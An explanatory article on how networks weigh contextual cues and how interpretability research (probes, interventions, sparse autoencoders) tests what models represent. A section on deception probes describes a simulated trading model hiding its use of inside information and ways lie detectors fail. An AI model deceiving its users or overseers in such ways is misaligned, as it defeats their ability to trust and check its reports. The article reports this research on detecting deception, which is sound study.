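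If a faulty lamp makes objects look blue or red at random, colour is no longer evidence. Suppose that under a good lamp, blue adds 1.39 to the total evidence and red subtracts 1.39. Cancelling colour's effect under the faulty lamp then means subtracting 1.39 for a blue object and adding 1.39 for a red one, so adding the same number for every object can't work. The network has to multiply the evidence from colour by 1 under the good lamp and by 0 under the faulty one. Multiplication in which one signal controls how much of another gets through is called *gating*.

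Attention can act as a gate, because its weights depend on the text. A transformer could give the word "blue" less weight after reading that the lamp is faulty. The weights in one attention head add up to 1, though, so less weight on one token means more on others. The *MLP block*, a small network with one hidden layer that follows attention in each layer of a transformer, can also act as a gate. Let colour be +1 for blue and −1 for red, and let lamp be 1 if the lamp is faulty and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units can then compute

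ReLU(colour − lamp) − ReLU(−colour − lamp)

which equals colour under the good lamp and 0 under the faulty one.

Transformers also contain *layer normalization*, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the next step uses it. This scales every component by the same number, so it can make a network more or less confident but can't strengthen one cue relative to another.

Some contextual cues are useful only if the network retrieves a stored fact about them. For example, the label "batch 12" on a crate helps a sorter only if the sorter remembers that batch 12 stayed too long in the kiln and came out purple and hard. In a network, a hidden unit in an MLP block could respond to "batch 12" and write "overheated" into the residual stream. The retrieved fact then acts as a bias or a gate. Here it is a gate, because it makes purple and hardness much weaker evidence against "blegg".

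These roles are easy to confuse when looking at a single object. Suppose a warning about the lamp lowers the log-odds of "blegg" for a blue object from 1.39 to 0. The network may have stopped using colour, or it may have become less likely to answer "blegg" for any object. Testing a red object distinguishes the two, because its log-odds should rise from −1.39 to 0 in the first case and fall to −2.77 in the second.

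### Feedback from words to letters

McClelland and Rumelhart's interactive activation model, published in 1981, was an influential early network model of context. They developed it to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately when it is part of a word. The model has units for pen strokes, for letters in each of four positions and for four-letter words. Strokes excite the letters that contain them, letters excite the words that contain them, and competing units inhibit one another. Active word units also send excitation back to their letters, which could make the model count the same evidence twice.

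Suppose ink covers part of the last letter of a word, so that the visible strokes fit K and R equally well. The first three letters, W, O and R, activate the unit for "work", which then supports K. No word unit supports R, because "worr" isn't a word. The network settles on K.

The feedback changes the prior for the letter by adding to the letter unit's input. It doesn't change the connections from strokes to letters, so the model has no gate. The model's stored knowledge is its list of words, and common words start with a higher activation, which acts as a prior over words.

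A transformer that predicts the next token has no feedback loop within a single pass. Each layer takes input from the layer before it, and each position takes input only from itself and earlier positions. If an unclear letter came before the rest of its word, the later letters could not change the activations at the unclear letter's position, so the network would have to combine the evidence at a later position.

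### Evidence in a very small transformer

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained transformers small enough for researchers to trace how they combine cues. Each network has two layers, a 16-dimensional residual stream and 4,051 parameters.

The training data consist of triplets with one token for a category and two for cues, in random order. The category has two equally likely values, and each cue matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each of the three contexts has its own six tokens. One might use tokens for blegg, rube, blue, red, egg and cube, while another uses six unrelated symbols. The input doesn't mark which tokens are cues.

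At a reliability of 0.8, one cue adds 1.39 to the log-odds, two agreeing cues add 2.77, and two disagreeing cues cancel. A cue also predicts the cue that hasn't appeared yet. The two match if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The ideal answers for all three contexts are:

| Seen so far | Prediction | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | Category matches it | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
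| Two agreeing cues | Category matches them | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Two disagreeing cues | Category matches the first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One cue | The other cue matches it | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the category token from training in one context whenever it came after both cues. The network could still learn what each cue meant in that context, but it could learn how to combine two cues only from the other contexts. They did this for each of the three contexts, training from 15 different starting points each time, for a total of 45 networks.

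The networks learned the structure of the data well. The order of the observed tokens barely affected their predictions. When the category token was present, changing the observed cue shifted their prediction of the other cue by no more than their usual error. Changing the category token shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.56 on average, close to the ideal 0.60. In the withheld cases, the error was about ten times the overall average but far below that of random predictions.

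#### Attention averages and normalization counts

Each token's vector has two main parts. The larger part represents the token's role (category, first cue or second cue), and the smaller part represents its value, along a direction that all three roles share. The vectors for a cue's two values are further apart in contexts with more reliable cues, so the vectors themselves partly encode how reliable a cue is. No token occurs in more than one context, so the networks never have to weight the same cue differently in different contexts. The experiment therefore tests whether a way of combining evidence transfers to a new context, but it doesn't test gating.

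In each network, only one of the two attention layers affects the predictions: the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. Mohammadpour and Franke found this by copying a layer's attention output from one run into another and measuring how far the final output moved toward that of the source run. The layer's weights depend on the tokens' positions, not their identities. It combines the current and previous tokens equally, and each token's contribution is 54% to 57% as large as it would be alone. The layer therefore approximately averages the two, since a sum would keep 100% of each contribution and an average would keep 50%.

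Averaging loses the number of cues. If a cue for one value is +1 and a cue for the other is −1, two agreeing cues average to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same as a single cue, but the ideal log-odds are twice as large for two agreeing cues as for one. Two disagreeing cues average to 0. Mohammadpour and Franke use the term *belief coordinate* for the direction along which the network stores its evidence about the category. At this stage, the coordinate has only three levels: positive, negative and zero.

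The final layer normalization restores most of the difference. The three role vectors, measured from their average, add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. If they are equally long, the role part of the residual stream is half as long after two cues as after one, while the value part stays the same. The normalization then divides by the overall size, which makes the value part larger after two cues than after one.

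For example, suppose that after one cue the role part has length 1 and the value part has length 0.2. The whole vector has length √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02, so normalization scales the value part to 0.2/1.02 = 0.196. After two agreeing cues, the role part has length 0.5 and the value part still has length 0.2. The whole vector now has length 0.54, so the normalized value part is 0.371, which is 1.89 times as large as before and close to the ideal factor of 2. In the trained networks, normalization accounted for most of the increase in log-odds, and the role part accounted for most of the shrinkage in the vector's length before normalization.

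This trick works for a triplet but would be less accurate with more cues. The category and the five blegg cues would need six role vectors. If these were equally long and as far apart as possible, and the value part were very small, then after normalization two, three, four and five agreeing cues would provide about 1.6, 2.2, 3.2 and 5 times as much evidence as one cue. Adding log-odds would give 2, 3, 4 and 5 times as much. A larger network could count cues in some other way.

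#### The withheld cases and the intervention

In the withheld context, one cue produced the right log-odds, but two agreeing cues produced log-odds that were too small. The squared size of the residual stream shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so normalization amplified the evidence less. In the simplified example, this would lower the factor from 1.89 to 1.39 and, at a reliability of 0.8, the probability from 0.93 to 0.87. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the network's components rather than a single cause. The way the networks had learned to pool cues carried over to the new context, but less precisely.

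To test whether the networks use the belief coordinate, the researchers added to the activations along it, just after attention, and then read two predictions. If the coordinate represents the category, both the category and the unseen cue should change, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. At a reliability of 0.8, that proportion is

P(other cue matches) − 0.5 = 0.6 × (P(category matches) − 0.5)

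Raising the category's probability from 0.80 to 0.94 should therefore raise the unseen cue's probability from 0.68 to 0.76. The networks followed this relation across the tested range, most closely when cues were most reliable. Adding one unit changed the category's log-odds slightly less than one cue would, and changed them more when the network had seen two cues, as the normalization account predicts.

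This is better evidence than an intervention that changes only one answer, because a direction that merely promoted the category token might not have changed the unseen cue.

Mohammadpour and Franke state that their results don't transfer directly to large models. They also point out that we can't determine the category's exact causal role from the data, because the same probabilities would arise if the first cue caused the category and the category caused the second cue. The category token appears in every triplet, so the networks often see the category they have to infer, and the researchers suggest studying categories that are never visible. The two cues are independent within each category, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such a network would discount correlated cues.

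### Ruling out hypotheses layer by layer

Many categories have more than two possible values, and some evidence eliminates values entirely. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on such a task. A hidden rule matches each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain possible for the next input. The ideal prediction gives each a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Memorizing rules couldn't help because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules and each sequence uses a new one.

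The transformer's uncertainty differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. In the comparison of architectures, a plain multilayer perceptron of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once, was off by 1.85 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the transformer as eliminating possibilities layer by layer. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier one. In the first layer, the keys for different inputs were nearly perpendicular, so later computation could address each input separately. Attention was broad in the early layers and concentrated on the remaining possibilities by the last layer. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important.

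The match with the ideal probabilities is strong evidence about what the network computes, but the evidence for step-by-step elimination is weaker. Removing a layer changes the input of every later layer, so a large error shows that the network needs the layer without showing what the layer does. The task also doesn't require several steps, since one attention layer could average the outputs that have already occurred and the output layer could subtract a large amount from the score of each. These networks may still use elimination across layers.

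Their second task is closer to a change in how much evidence a cue provides. A hidden state moves among five values and produces one of five symbols at each step. A header at the start of each sequence gives the probabilities of the moves and symbols for that sequence only. The same symbol can therefore be strong evidence for a state in one sequence and almost no evidence in the next, so a fixed weight for each symbol can't work.

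On sequences with 20 predictions, the training length, the transformer's uncertainty differed from the ideal by only 0.000075 bits. On sequences with 50, the error rose to 0.029 bits. A version without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longer sequences, which is a severe failure because the largest possible uncertainty with five symbols is 2.32 bits.

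Transformers can thus learn from context how much weight to give a cue. It is less clear which of their parts does the multiplication. Agarwal and colleagues compared how well probes could read the ideal uncertainty before and after each block. They argue from this that attention mainly fetches the relevant information and the MLP blocks do most of the numerical updating. But the paper gives two opposite meanings for the sign of the probe measure, so the result is hard to rely on. The researchers also leave open whether large models trained on natural text work the same way.

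### Recognizing a known category and learning a new one

Sometimes the right category was not in the training data. Suppose a network has learned three biased dice that roll a six 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. If a new die rolls a six 60% of the time, no mixture of the three known dice can give a six more than a 30% chance. A network that counts the rolls in the current sequence can get much closer. After 60 sixes in 100 rolls, and with no prior preference for any set of probabilities, the best prediction is (60 + 1)/(100 + 6) = 0.58.

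Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found both methods in the same small transformers. They trained networks on rolls of biased dice, sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one, and linear regression. The category variable, which they call the task, is the hidden die in the first case and the hidden rule in the other two.

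When there are three known tasks, each has a *task vector*, which is the network's average activation after it has read enough to identify that task, minus the average over all tasks. Earlier in a sequence, the activation is close to a weighted mix of the three vectors, and the weights track the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for the tasks. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the mix is about 0.7 of the first vector, 0.2 of the second and 0.1 of the third.

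Distance along such a mix of task vectors measures probability, whereas equal steps along Mohammadpour and Franke's belief coordinate change log-odds by roughly equal amounts. If evidence raises the probability of one of two dice from 0.94 to 0.999, the mix moves only 6% of the distance between the two task vectors, although the log-odds rise from about 2.8 to 6.9. Anyone reading confidence from a model's activations therefore needs to know which scale the model uses.

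Yan and colleagues tested the task vectors by replacing the network's mix with one they chose at random. They compared the network's predictions with those implied by the chosen mix using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences of dependent symbols. When they assigned the vectors to the wrong tasks, it was much higher, at 0.14 to 0.20.

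The researchers then gave three common tasks 90% of the training sequences and divided the rest among many rare ones. When there were enough rare tasks, the networks learned to handle tasks they had never seen, using directions that contained statistics of the current sequence and were nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Removing the task-vector directions from the dice network raised its error on common tasks by 211% of the reduction in error that context had provided, but by only 12% on new tasks. Removing the nearly perpendicular directions raised the error by 4% on common tasks and 96% on new ones, by the same measure. Removing random directions made little difference.

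The change of method seems to depend on how much data each rare task has. Adding rare tasks while keeping the total data fixed leaves less for each one, so the network can't learn them individually. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per task constant, the change did not occur within the range they could test.

The account applies only when a few recent tokens, together with the task, determine what comes next. In a task with nested brackets hidden among other symbols, the network kept track of the whole sequence of earlier brackets, and its activations no longer settled near one point per task. Natural language also has nested structure, so simple task vectors may not describe every category in a text.

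### Context in large language models

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They gave it statements by one of three personas and measured how close its activations were to each persona's vector. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This weight may not be the model's actual probability. If each statement were only twice as likely from its own persona as from either of the other two, eight independent statements would raise the probability above 0.99. The researchers call their evidence from pretrained models observational, since they didn't intervene on the persona vectors.

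Context can also change how a model represents familiar words. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations", 2025), researchers arranged concepts in a ring unrelated to their meanings, then gave a language model sequences that moved from one neighbour to the next. With enough of this text, the model's activations for the concepts suddenly reorganized into the ring. When the concepts were days of the week, the new arrangement appeared without overriding the one from earlier training, so the model could represent both the usual relation between Monday and Tuesday and the one introduced by the text.

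The study measured the change with the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring concepts. This energy fell as the text got longer. It could also fall if all the activations moved closer together, but that alone wouldn't produce a ring. The measurement doesn't test whether the arrangement affects the model's predictions. One way to test this would be to move one concept's activation to a different place on the ring and check whether the model predicts its new neighbours.

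#### A diagnosis that the prompt doesn't name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, intervened on a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how features contribute to one another and to a particular output. To make the graphs, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. The substitute, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, has 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. The researchers used the graphs to form hypotheses about how the model works, then tested them by changing the features in the original model.

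In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for the condition were active. Pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

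Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features. Features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in the bile duct disorders. So the model's answer had depended on a category it inferred from several cues, and suppressing that category shifted it to the next diagnosis.

The experiment doesn't show how pregnancy affected the diagnosis. Pregnancy could add a fixed amount to the evidence for preeclampsia, or it could make high blood pressure count for more. Four prompts that combine a pregnant or non-pregnant patient with high or normal blood pressure could help separate these possibilities. Pregnancy would be acting like a prior if high blood pressure raised the preeclampsia features equally in both patients, and like a gate if it raised them only in the pregnant patient. The model's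 answers alone might not reveal the difference, because a very low prior can also keep the model from diagnosing preeclampsia in someone who isn't pregnant.

The role of the features is clearer in a simpler case from the same study. Given a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then output "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the output to "Sacramento", so the answer depended on an intermediate step that identified the state.

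The other case resembles a change of prior. In ordinary text, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although no known athlete has that name. In a conversation with a user, it apologized and said it couldn't find him. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features by default, and features for well-known people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. But these interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

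Attribution graphs are least informative about gating by attention, because they treat the attention weights for a prompt as fixed and don't show what set them. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model gives the opposite of "small", features for "opposite" seemed to change where the model attended, but the graph couldn't represent this step. They also estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

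#### One category for many questions

After inferring "blegg" from context, a model may have to predict the object's metal, glow or texture, so it would benefit from making the category available for all of these predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude does something like this.

The term *global workspace* comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report, reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, the tool that the researchers used to look for a counterpart in language models. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. Averaging these effects over many contexts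 shows which activations make the model more likely to say a particular word later. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates it in a band of intermediate layers.

Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use the same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The context determines both the category and which fact to recall. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its higher-order abilities. This experiment tests the causal role of the J-space as a whole, but it doesn't by itself show how the model weighs several unreliable cues before "France" or "blegg" becomes active there.

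The Jacobian lens also selects for representations that have a similar effect in many contexts. Suppose a direction makes the model more likely to say "blegg" under a good lamp and less likely, by the same amount, under a faulty one. Its average effect is 0, so the lens could overlook it, even though the model uses it whenever the lamp matters.

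## How researchers test whether a trained model represents the category

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of naming a direction "blegg" when it represents something that usually accompanies bleggs. This mistake is easy to make in a factory where the lamp matches the category on 95% of objects.

### Probes

A researcher trains a probe on the activations for some labelled objects and measures how often it classifies other objects correctly. High accuracy means the activations contain information that predicts the category, but it doesn't show what that information is.

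Suppose the activations contain two features. One is +1 under the white lamp and −1 under the blue one. The other is +1 for bleggs and −1 for rubes but is wrong for 5% of objects, whichever lamp is on. A probe could read either feature alone, or weight both equally and toss a coin when they disagree:

| What the probe reads | Ordinary objects | Lamp and category conflict | Lamp chosen at random |
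|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Both equally | 95% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Category only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All three probes are 95% accurate on ordinary objects and would be just as accurate on any new sample from the same factory. A researcher can distinguish the probes only by using objects on which lamp and category conflict. About five in 100 ordinary objects are like this, so the researcher usually has to create more.

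### Withheld combinations and conflicting cues

Researchers can withhold a combination of cues from the probe, as Lovering and Pavlick did, or from the network itself, as Mohammadpour and Franke did. The second test is harder because the network can't have learned the answer for that combination. Researchers can rarely use it on a large language model, since they seldom know everything its training text contained.

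A *cue-conflict test* shows a network two cues that point to different answers and records which cue its answer follows. Park, Lee and colleagues did this with photographs that had textures from the wrong class. Ordinary test images would not have revealed the networks' reliance on texture, because in those images the texture matches the object.

Passing a conflict test shows only that the network doesn't depend on the cue the researcher varied. If bleggs also tend to arrive on a dustier belt, the network could still use the dust to identify them when the lamp is chosen at random. Failing is ambiguous too, because edited inputs look odd and a network may do badly on anything odd. To check for this, the researcher can edit other inputs in the same way but with cues that agree.

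### A probe for deception

Truth is a difficult category to probe because it correlates with many other features. False statements are often unusual sequences of words, so a probe could learn "unusual" instead of "false". Negation separates the two, since "Paris is not the capital of Spain" is true but unusual. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that earlier probes trained on plain statements failed to generalize to negated ones.

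Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, had better results with Llama 3.3 70B. One training set for their probes contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They then tested the probe in more realistic situations, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

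A probe trained on this contrast could learn to detect the instruction to deceive instead of deception. The trading test makes that less likely, because nobody tells the model to lie there. But text in which a model deceives someone may still share other features with the training examples, such as a motive stated in the prompt.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, and the lies vary in the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief it lies about. The researchers tried three detection methods, and all of them systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied. A detector would fail in this way if it relied on features that usually accompany lies, or if it detected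 one kind of lie well but models represent other kinds differently.

A stricter conflict test would include a model reading a villain's lines in a play, a model making an honest mistake, and a model misleading someone with a true statement. A probe for deception should respond only to the last.

### Interventions

An intervention can show that a network uses a direction, but that direction may include features the researcher didn't intend to change. Suppose a network has the two features above and answers from the lamp feature alone. A researcher subtracts the average activations for rubes from those for bleggs and adds the difference to a rube's activations, and the network now answers "blegg". Bleggs average 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on the lamp feature and rubes average −0.9. Each group has the same average on the category feature as on the lamp feature, so the added vector moves both features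 by 1.8. If the researcher computes the difference only from objects under the white lamp, the vector moves the category feature by 1.8 but doesn't move the lamp feature, so the network's answer doesn't change.

The same problem appears in language models. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for families of words, such as fruit and its members, in the small model Pythia-160M. Adding a family's parent direction made the model favour the parent category, subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had less effect. But adding the direction for one member of the family shifted the output just as much, so these controls, though sensible, were not enough to identify the parent direction as the model's "fruit" feature. If the direction for "apple" is the "fruit" direction plus something specific to apples, adding "apple" also adds "fruit". *HiPACE*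 therefore claims a causal role only for the family's directions taken together.

Researchers can also check what an intervention leaves unchanged. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RAVEL, which tests, for example, whether changing a city's country in the activations also changes its language. The *cause* score is how often the intended property changes, the *isolation* score is how often the others stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. An intervention that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, averaging 0.5, so it is better to look at the two scores separately.

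### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes and most interventions require a researcher to decide in advance which category to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each number in f belongs to one dictionary entry, which papers usually call a *latent*. The entry's row in Wₑ, its *encoder*, determines when it is active, and its column in W_d, its *decoder*, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the squared error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty λ on the total activity in f. Some versions instead keep only the k most active entries and set the rest to 0. Each dictionary that Jin and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 entries, about 28 times the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream. Researchers name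 an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Sparse autoencoders work well if the underlying features are rare and unrelated. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) trained one with four entries on artificial activations built from four independent features, and each entry matched one feature perfectly. Correlated features cause one of two errors, depending on whether the autoencoder has enough entries.

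### Too few entries: hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts with a dictionary that has one entry for two features. If we call the parent feature "blegg" and the child feature "purple", then only bleggs are purple. The two features are perpendicular unit vectors. An ordinary blegg, with only the parent feature, appears 30% of the time, a purple blegg, with both features, appears 10% of the time, and neither feature is present the rest of the time.

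Suppose the entry uses the same unit vector as encoder and decoder, at an angle θ from "blegg" towards "purple", with no biases. The squared error is then sin²θ for an ordinary blegg and 1 − sin 2θ for a purple one, so the average error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A pure "blegg" entry has θ = 0 and an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when θ is 17 degrees and the entry is 0.96 of "blegg" plus 0.29 of "purple". This entry reconstructs every ordinary blegg as slightly purple, but that adds less error than the entry removes on purple bleggs. If purple bleggs appear 30% of the time and ordinary ones 10%, the best angle is 40 degrees, and the entry is close to an equal mixture.

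The researchers call this *hedging*. The squared error causes it, and a sparsity penalty doesn't help because the entry is active for the same objects whether or not it mixes in purple. One hidden unit learned to represent "blegg" from five cues by the same calculation. Mixing was useful in that case because the researcher wanted what the cues had in common, but here anyone who uses the entry to make an object more like a blegg also makes it more purple.

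Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the entry for one includes a negative amount of the other. If they have a weak positive correlation and each can occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary, added 64 entries and trained it further. If the old entries contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, further training should remove those parts. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected from random directions. They found hedging in all the dictionaries they tested for Gemma 2 2B, which had 128 to 65,536 entries, and it was worst in the small ones. When they added a single entry, it learned to represent style-sheet code in web pages. The old entry that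 lost the largest component along the new direction represented an attribute that pages use to link such code.

### Enough entries: absorption

A dictionary with two entries could represent a purple blegg accurately by activating "blegg" and "purple" at strength 1 each. But the second entry can instead learn the direction halfway between the two features. A purple blegg then activates only that entry, at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. With the frequencies above, average activity falls from 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44, so the sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement.

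The first entry now means "blegg, unless purple". This is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues first described in 2024. The entry's strongest examples would all be bleggs, so they would not reveal that it misses purple ones. This error is especially bad for a category with unreliable cues, because the unusual members are the ones that show whether a network has learned more than what a typical member looks like.

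In the original case, from Gemma 2 2B, one dictionary entry appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines how often an entry is right when active with the share of relevant words that activate it. The entry was inactive on "short", although both the model and a probe correctly identified the word as starting with S. An entry for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main entry's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

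The researchers then switched off the "short" entry, which reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other entry did. When they removed the probe's direction from the entry before switching it off, there was no significant effect. The model was therefore using "starts with S" for this word, but the dictionary had encoded that information in the "short" entry. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

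| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
| Features with their own entry | Only one of the two | Both |
| Relation it requires | Any correlation | A hierarchy |
| Effect on the parent's entry | Mixes in part of the child | Goes silent when the child is present |
| In larger dictionaries | Milder | Worse |

### Attempts to repair the dictionary

The SAEBench benchmark scores absorption as the share of a concept's cases that its main entry misses and other entries cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main entry misses three of ten words and other entries cover them, so the score is 30%.

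*Matryoshka* sparse autoencoders reduce this error by requiring the first few entries to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. An early "blegg" entry must still activate for purple bleggs, because the smallest group doesn't include the purple entry. Across five training runs of each design on Gemma 2 2B, Jin and colleagues measured an average absorption score of 0.036 for Matryoshka autoencoders and 0.191 for standard ones. However, the small groups are still subject to hedging, in which a dictionary with too few entries mixes correlated features together.

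Hedging pushes the parent's encoder towards the child and absorption pushes it away, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the smaller groups less weight in training. In an artificial case, a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. In Gemma 2 2B, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several scores over both the standard and Matryoshka designs. However, a single set of weights can't balance the errors for every pair of features.

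Jin and colleagues' own method, C²R, penalizes spreading a concept's activity across entries with similar directions. It had less absorption than the standard design, with no loss of reconstruction quality. The Matryoshka dictionaries had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations slightly worse.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary by allowing a child entry to be active only when its parent is. In GPT-2 small, this reduced absorption about as much as the Matryoshka design. They also found that researchers can't identify parents from activity alone. For example, an entry for words about time met the usual definition of a parent because it was active whenever an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. But its activity was very low in those cases, and the two entries were unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also require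 the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept.

If the penalty on each active entry is high enough, a dictionary may lose the members of a category and keep only the parent. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption in *HiPACE*, although it is almost the reverse of the "starts with S" case. Suppose k members of a family are present at once, and each consists of the parent's direction plus its own part of size α. Using an entry for each member costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the parent's entry costs λ plus an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

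λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 for two members and 0.125 for five. Families whose members often occur together therefore lose those members at a lower penalty. In two layers of Pythia-160M, dictionaries followed the predicted order on families the researchers had not used to develop their measure, with correlations of −0.605 and −0.914. The researchers had adopted this measure after finding that family size dominated their preregistered measure.

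Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so these scores are indirect. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides large artificial datasets in which the features, their correlations and their hierarchies are known. Every feature in this data is a direction by design, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model.

### Concepts as sets

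*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of its examples and a dictionary entry as the set of inputs that activate it. It defines three increasingly strict kinds of match between them. An entry *detects* a concept if every example activates it, so an entry that is always active detects every concept. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive for everything else in the data. It *approximates* the concept if the two sets also match on possible inputs outside the data. Several entries can match a concept jointly, in which case an input counts as a member only if it activates all of them.

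By these definitions, the entry for "blegg, unless purple" doesn't even detect "blegg". The hedged entry separates bleggs perfectly, because it is active for all bleggs and nothing else. Its direction is faulty, but comparing the set of inputs that activate it with the set of bleggs can't reveal this. The hedged entry is therefore safe to use for finding bleggs, but not for interventions.

The framework also gives exact conditions for what entries with ReLUs can separate. One entry divides the space with a flat boundary, and several together can enclose a region without dents or holes. They can separate a concept only if no other object lies between its examples. In the sea-blue spheroid example, the objects containing vanadium meet this condition. They have exactly one of the two properties, and two boundaries are enough to exclude objects with neither or both. "Not purple" fails the condition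 if colour runs from red through purple to blue, because the purple objects lie between its members. These results establish whether suitable entries can exist, but don't show whether training finds them.

An entry can be active for every example of a category without being specific to that category. For example, an entry that is active for every tiger may also be active for every car. A researcher who searches for entries that are active for tigers will find it, but examining everything that activates it would not lead to the label "tiger".

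### Searching for belief geometries

If a model tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, its activations could form a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner and uncertainty in between. Researchers have found such shapes in small transformers in cases where they knew the hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for them in Gemma 2 9B, where nobody knows what the states would be.

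One researcher grouped the 16,384 entries of a public dictionary by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each group, he fitted a shape with a few corners to the part of the activations that the group reconstructs. This produced 13 candidates with three or four corners. In an earlier test on a small transformer trained on artificial data, the method recovered all five hidden factors, but only roughly, with an average R² of 0.61.

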